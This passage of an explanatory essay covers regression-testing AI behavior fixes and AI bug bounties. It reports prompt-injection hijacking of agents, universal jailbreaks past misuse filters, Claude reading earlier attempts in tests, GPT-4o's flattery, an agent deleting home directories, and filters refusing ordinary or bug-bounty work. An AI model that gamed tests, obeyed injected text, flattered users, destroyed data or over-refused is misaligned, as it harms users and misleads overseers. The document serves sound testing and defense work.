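5. **Hold some variants out.** Nobody who edits the prompt or trains the model should see them. Hold out whole groups, such as every Polish document, not just rewordings.
6. **Record a failure rate for each version.** Start with new runs of the version in the report. Don't count the user's own failure, because it is in the test only because it failed.

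The record might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Version | Cases used in the repair | Held-out cases | Opposite cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the report | 12% | 12% | 1% |
| After the repair | 0% | 6% | 1% |
| Next major version | 8% | 8% | 1% |

The repair removed the failure from the cases that engineers had worked on, but only halved it in other cases. Most of the benefit disappeared in the next version. Someone who had stored only the original prompt and ran it once on each version would probably have seen it pass every time after the repair.

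A developer doesn't need many such tests at first. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests that includes past failures whenever the model, the prompts or the main reference documents change.

Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci*, a course page about tests that run automatically when code or settings change, gives an example from an insurer. In the test, a coding agent has to add debugging messages to the software that shows customers the status of a claim. Each run starts from the code as it was before a programmer did that job. The agent's copy doesn't include the test files, so the agent can't read the checks.

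In the example, someone shortens the agent's standing instructions and deletes a line telling it not to log whole responses. The deletion looks safe because a separate script already searches for fields labeled as personal data. The agent then logs an unlabeled field containing an invented customer's name and phone number. Four of the five checks pass, including that script, but the fifth fails, so the line goes back in. This is a good way to protect a prompt fix, because the test shows people who never saw the original complaint why a line is there.

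### When the test is wrong, too easy or known to the model

A poor scoring rule can make a fix look smaller than it is. Suppose the true failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, but the grader also rejects 5% of good answers. The measured rate then falls from 14.5% to about 6%, so a 90% reduction looks like a 59% reduction.

Real grading errors can be much larger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. When a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than too hard.

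If the grader is a model, the developer has to control its version too. Yu and colleagues tested models working as graders, so their results apply directly here. An update to the grader can change a product's score even when the product hasn't changed. The simplest precaution is to save the old answers and have the new grader score them again before comparing versions.

Regression tests that every version passes are still worth keeping, because easy tests are the ones that reveal negative flips. In Cacioli's experiment, Llama 3.1 did reliably worse than Llama 3 on 105 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Easy tests can run less often, perhaps only before a release. They can't show improvement, and Anthropic advises adding new cases as old ones stop distinguishing good configurations from bad ones.

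A test can also leak to the model. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the history of earlier attempts, which was still in the project's files. If a developer publishes its test cases, or users post the original complaint online, the text may also end up in the next model's training data. Developers can check for this by writing new variants of the test for each major version. If the model fails 1% of the old cases and 10% of equally difficult new ones, it has probably learned the old test rather than the behavior.

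### Old repairs after a version is retired

Whether a fix still works in a new model depends partly on where it was made. A fix to the harness or the serving software can stay in place, although the new model may use that software differently. A fix in the weights is lost unless the developer trains the new model with the same examples or rewards. A line added to the prompt remains, but it may no longer work or may do harm, which is one reason Anthropic now tests Claude Code's prompt changes on each model separately.

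Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe this problem from a customer's side in *Prompt Migration*. Their company, Tursio, sells a search program that turns questions into database queries. Tursio had adjusted its prompts until GPT-4-32k, an early version of GPT-4, passed every test. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. The newer models made errors such as inventing column names or leaving out filters that the question only implied. After Tursio added explicit rules against such errors to its prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

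The lower scores show that a customer has to redo some repairs with every change of model. They aren't evidence that the newer models were worse, because Tursio had fitted both its prompts and its tests to the old one. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview. To try out new models, Tursio has since built a separate set of 110 questions from its customers' use, including some questions that earlier models had failed.

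Customers can control when they change versions if the developer offers snapshots, which are dated versions it promises not to change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using snapshots where available and testing after every update, even minor ones. Snapshots made the 2023 study of GPT-4 possible, though Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept them for only a few months.

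A model snapshot keeps the weights the same, but the system that runs them can still change, as Claude's faults in August 2025 showed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a possible example. A database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 one day, then failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause, though random variation could produce the same result.

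### Whether users can check a fix

A user with access to both the old and new versions can run them on the same cases, in random order and on the same day. This comparison is the best evidence an outsider can get, and it doesn't depend on the developer's figures. Users of open models can keep the old weights for as long as they like.

A user who can no longer run the old version has to rely on records of earlier runs. Suppose the user counted 12 failures in 60 runs before a repair and gets none in 60 runs afterwards. If the failure rate were still 20%, the chance of 60 clean runs would be about one in 650,000. The user can be confident that this failure has become rarer, but can't tell whether the announced repair was responsible, since the developer may also have changed the model, the prompt or a filter.

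Few people count failures before they complain, and a single user could hardly run enough sessions to measure a fault that appears in one out of 400. Most users of chat apps therefore have to trust the developer's figures. A developer could make those figures easier to check by publishing some test cases with each version's failure rate, and by letting outside testers use a retired version for a while. With such access, outsiders could have measured how often the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered people.

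## What bug bounties for model behavior have shown

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report qualifying faults. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now also pay for some faults in how their models behave. Bounties could provide good evidence of whether a fix worked, because the reporter already knows how to trigger the fault and could try again afterwards.

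Most companies that sell AI products don't invite such reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI faults. Three policies accepted jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and eight rejected them. One accepted hallucinations (things a model makes up) and six rejected them. Companies' reasons for excluding AI faults included that the faults had no measurable impact (eight companies), were expected behavior (seven), were hard to reproduce (five) or couldn't be patched (two).

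As a result, the programs miss many of the failures that happen in public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of the companies accepted vulnerability reports about these problems.

### What the three companies pay for

OpenAI opened its public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, for risks that don't count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) puts risks involving agents first. For example, an attacker might put instructions in a web page that make an agent reading it send the attacker its user's private data. The program also covers leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways around its account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks, such as those that only make a model rude or reveal something a search engine would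 easily find.

Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, launched in October 2025, likewise pays for reports of harmful actions and data leaks but not jailbreaks or hallucinations. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) instead ask people to report bad content through the product's feedback button. The button records the model version and the user's context, and Google expects to correct such problems by training the whole model over a longer period. Using the button is sensible because reporting forms often leave out the version, but excluding these problems from the bounty means the program provides no evidence about whether the corrections work.

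Anthropic pays for some of what the other two exclude. It offers bounties for universal jailbreaks that get past the filters meant to stop Claude from helping people make weapons. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a dangerous subject. OpenAI has run private bounties of the same kind, including its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

The table also draws on SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, and a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

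| Program | Proof required | Payment | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Consistent reproduction, material harm and a suggested repair | $250 to $7,500 | Safety and security teams triage together |
| OpenAI, private biology bounty | One prompt that gets answers to all five test questions | $25,000 for the first; smaller awards possible | Vetted applicants; all findings confidential |
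| Anthropic, bounties on misuse filters | Detailed answers across a fixed set of questions | Up to $15,000 in 2024 and $35,000 in 2026 | Mainly by invitation; the 2026 program requires confidentiality |
| Google, AI reward program | Clear harm to security, or abuse | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 for an outstanding report | Content problems go to product feedback |

OpenAI narrows its public program considerably by requiring a suggested fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the rules as offering rewards "for bug fixes" and not for general product improvements. The fault must also be one an attacker could abuse. An outsider can fairly easily propose a new permission check, but usually can't tell whether a bad answer comes from the weights, the prompt or the servers.

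The program would therefore probably not have paid for most of the failures users reported in 2025 and 2026. GPT-4o's flattery needed no attacker, and the lasting fix was retraining. GPT-5.6 caused material harm by deleting home directories, but this involved no attacker either, and nobody could reproduce it on demand.

### The 50% rule

OpenAI accepts a report that an attacker's text hijacked an agent only if the behavior is reproducible at least 50% of the time. This screens out flukes, so staff spend less time looking for faults they may never see. Saving that time matters more now that large numbers of AI-written reports have forced some companies to suspend their bounties, according to Ars Technica's *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*.

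The rule also makes a fix easy to check, because a fault that used to occur half the time needs only five clean runs, compared with about 3,000 for one that occurred once in 1,000 runs.

However, the harm an attack does depends on how often it is tried as well as how often it works. A hijacking that works in one of every 1,000 uses would miss the 50% threshold but still succeed about 1,000 times over a million uses. An attack that works 60% of the time would meet the threshold, but on an obscure page that only 100 agents ever visit, it would succeed about 60 times. Attackers can also keep trying. If an attack on one person's agent works 10% of the time, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

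Staff can misjudge whether an attack meets the threshold. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many times to try each attack. If staff try each one ten times and accept those that succeed at least five times, they will reject an attack with a true success rate of 50% about 38% of the time and accept one with a true rate of 40% about 37% of the time.

A short retest after the repair can mislead too. If the repair cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 20%, the attack will still fail in all five runs 33% of the time, and OpenAI could close the report on an attack that works one time in five. Showing that the rate is probably below 5% would take 59 runs in which the attack never succeeds. That is still far fewer runs than it takes to confirm the repair of a rare fault, so there is little reason to stop at five.

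The forum critique calls the 50% threshold far too high and suggests that a single case might be enough. It treats the threshold as covering every safety report, though OpenAI's announcement applies it only to hijacking. The critique also quotes a more flexible passage from the program's rules, under which OpenAI will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher shows that the result wasn't a fluke. It is unclear which rule would apply to a very damaging hijacking that worked 10% of the time.

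Accepting a single case would make fabricated reports hard to reject. OpenAI might do better to ask how many attempts a researcher made as well as how many succeeded. Three successes in 3,000 attempts, with session IDs that OpenAI could look up, would be good evidence of a real but rare fault. OpenAI could then base the reward on the likely number of victims and the damage to each. Few researchers would pay for 3,000 attempts, so OpenAI would probably have to provide free usage or run the test itself.

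### Six rewards at OpenAI

A few days after the public launch, the program's page on the bounty platform Bugcrowd showed two rewarded reports with an average payment of $500, according to DIGIT. By the time of the forum critique, six reports had been rewarded, and the average over the previous three months was $250, the minimum payment.

The critique gives July 2025 as the program's start, eight months before OpenAI announced it. Both dates may be right if OpenAI first ran the program privately, and the payments are some evidence that it did. The three-month average equals the $250 minimum, so every reward in those months was exactly $250. The two early rewards averaged $500, so at least one was more than $250 and must date from before March. Six rewards is a low total even for two months, and the rate is lower still if the program ran for eleven.

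For comparison, OpenAI's security bounty had accepted 14 vulnerabilities by the day after its announcement in April 2023, and most had earned $200 to $300 (Fortune, 2023). So the safety program's small early payments are normal, but it is unusual to have made so few. The security program had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). A year later the total had reached 409, an increase of about 17 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The security program also pays up to $100,000, more than 13 times the maximum for a safety report, so a skilled researcher has good reason to look for security holes instead.

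The critic thinks the most likely explanation for the six rewards is that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust. Perhaps few people had heard of the program. OpenAI can also move reports between its two programs, so some faults in agents may count toward the security total. The critic raises the possibility that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money.

The number of rewards isn't enough to settle this without the number of reports and an estimate of how hard people looked. Six rewards would suggest that few people took part if there were ten reports, but strict rules, poor reports or both if there were 1,000. The critic complains that OpenAI doesn't disclose what it has accepted or rejected, and proposes that it publish real examples with the reasons and the amounts paid.

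The other proposals would mostly bring in more reports. They include:

- advertising the bounty inside the chatbot;
- paying for jailbreaks that reveal dangerous information, and for scheming by the model, such as blackmail;
- offering larger rewards for the worst faults;
- letting people without a track record qualify for private programs by showing their skill in a test environment;
- having a model grade public submissions, to save staff time.

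The critic also wants companies to study whether their bounties help, since the bounties may make a negligible difference. This is the most useful proposal for judging fixes, provided that the study keeps tracking each report after the company pays for it.

### Test, repair and retest at Anthropic

Anthropic's bounties on its misuse filters are the clearest public example of repeated testing and repair. The filters check what a user sends and what Claude writes. In August 2024, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an unreleased version. It held a public demonstration of a later version from February 3 to 10, 2025.

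| | First bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four participants or teams answered all eight; one had a universal jailbreak |
| Paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first bounty. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions. One seemed to at first, but the researchers traced its success to an error in how they had deployed the system, not to the filters, so the software around the model needed testing too, as it had with Codex and Claude Code.

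The prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, a serious flaw in a product. Anthropic retrained the filters to reduce this, then replayed a random tenth of the bounty's queries. With ordinary safety training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 0.5% with the prototype filters and even fewer with the improved ones. The improved filters also wrongly refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. This is unusually good evidence of a repair, since Anthropic measured both the failure and the main side effect. But Sharma and colleagues caution that people had aimed those attacks at the old filters, and nobody had yet tried to defeat the new ones.

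The February demonstration tested improved filters against new attacks, this time only on chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week so that everyone was testing the same version, though this would have been risky in a real product.

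Finding one universal jailbreak in the newer filters and none in the older ones doesn't show that the newer filters were weaker. If people find one every 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the questions differed and people get better as they learn a system. Everyone who completed the demonstration needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

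The demonstration also tested having a model grade the reports. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions, and it regraded the work of two participants who had stopped one question short. So a model can handle most of the grading, but a bounty that pays thousands of dollars for a pass still needs people to check close cases.

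The payments were modest for the time involved, averaging about $20 an hour for the first bounty and $15 for the demonstration, based on estimated hours. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) calculates a rate of $520 an hour from a top reward of $26,000 and the 50 hours a skilled person might need. Someone deciding whether to take part also has to consider the much larger chance of earning nothing.

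In May 2025 Anthropic ran another invitation-only bounty on updated filters, with rewards of up to $25,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the participants went on to test Claude Opus 4, which was released that month with the filters in place. Outsiders could therefore attack the product customers were using as well as a prototype.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a plan for staff to rank successful reports by severity and try to strengthen the filters within days or weeks. They can do this by having a model write many variations of the reported attack and training a filter on them. In Anthropic's research, this greatly reduced the success of similar attacks and helped somewhat less against different ones. The safeguards report estimates that many adjustments take one to ten days and that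 a new kind of defense takes weeks or months.

The safeguards report also mentions that the bounty and other tests found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that effective remedies were "available" for all of them, though these may not have been in the product yet. Anthropic didn't publish how often each reported attack worked before and after the fix.

The company kept largely the same method when it tested its next generation of filters, with eight questions and the same half-detail standard (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). Its query count left out users whose requests the filters refused 5% of the time or less, because some people might have joined for free access to the model. Otherwise, ordinary use would have been counted as failed attacks and made the filters seem stronger.

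Even a long search that finds no jailbreak is limited evidence that none exists. Value The Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* reports that over 1,000 hours of bounty testing before Claude Fable 5's launch in 2026 found no universal jailbreak. At the rate of discovery in the February 2025 demonstration, 1,000 hours of testing would find none 76% of the time. Claims of a successful jailbreak appeared around June 10, and Anthropic denied them.

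### After the reward

A paid report shows that someone found a fault and that the company accepted it. Somebody has to run the attack again to show that the company repaired the fault, and run it on later versions to show that the repair lasted.

The best public figures on later versions come from a third party, Mozilla's AI bug bounty 0DIN, which keeps the jailbreaks it has bought and tries them on new models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing.

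The drop from 130 to 11 suggests that Anthropic's defenses improved a lot, even if the final count would have been somewhat higher. But these counts aren't failure rates, because they depend on how many jailbreaks 0DIN had stored and how many times it tried each one. The 11 jailbreaks that still worked were also not necessarily failed repairs. Anthropic may never have seen some of them, and it may have blocked others in an earlier version, which would make them regressions. 0DIN could distinguish these cases by recording when it told Anthropic about each jailbreak.

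People who report failures seem to hear more about whether their report qualifies than about what happens to it afterward. In Anthropic's first bounty, participants learned which of their answers had met the standard and could usually try once more. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI faults commit to some level of service, such as a response time, compared with 31% of other policies. Even a prompt response can come long before a fix.

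Ordinary software security has a clearer routine for the later steps. A company usually releases a patched version and publishes an advisory that names the affected versions, and the researcher can run the original attack on both the old and patched versions. Some AI faults fit this routine well. Piao and colleagues point to an advisory from Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, for a fault that let an attacker's text run commands through its agent. Still, earlier research they cite found that people who report ordinary software bugs often complain of slow replies, disputes over severity and little feedback.

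The routine fits less well when the model itself is at fault. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contrast a security hole, which needs a fix, with a risk of abuse that is "often inherent to product features". Google may be able to reduce such a risk but not remove it. An announcement that the company has fixed such a fault would mean little without figures for how often it occurred before and after.

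Secrecy makes the rates harder to get. OpenAI's biology bounty put every prompt, answer, finding and message under a confidentiality agreement. Keeping a working attack secret makes sense when it could help someone make a weapon. But a company could publish the dates of a report and its repair, and the attack's success rate on each date, without revealing the method. Sharma and colleagues published such rates for a set of attacks.

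No published study seems to have measured what share of bounty reports lead to a lasting fix. Piao and colleagues examined policies rather than outcomes, and recommend comparing how different policies affect reporting and repair. Such a study would need the companies' records, including the reports they rejected. An unpaid report can leave a better public record than a paid one. For example, when Fitch reported the slowdown in Codex, anyone could read the report, the change that fixed the problem, and the number of the release that included the fix.

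In July 2026 Anthropic announced another bounty, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to score a jailbreak's severity. The score would cover how much ability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how broad that ability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easy the jailbreak is to find. A shared score should make triage more consistent between companies, and it could help them measure partial fixes if they score the same jailbreak again after a fix.

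All of these filter bounties pay only for dangerous requests that get through, so a developer has to separately measure overcorrection, when the filter blocks harmless requests, as Anthropic did in 2025. Overcorrection can also affect the people who look for bugs. In its description of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists bug bounty work among the legitimate security activities it expects the model to block until the company can better limit access to people it trusts.
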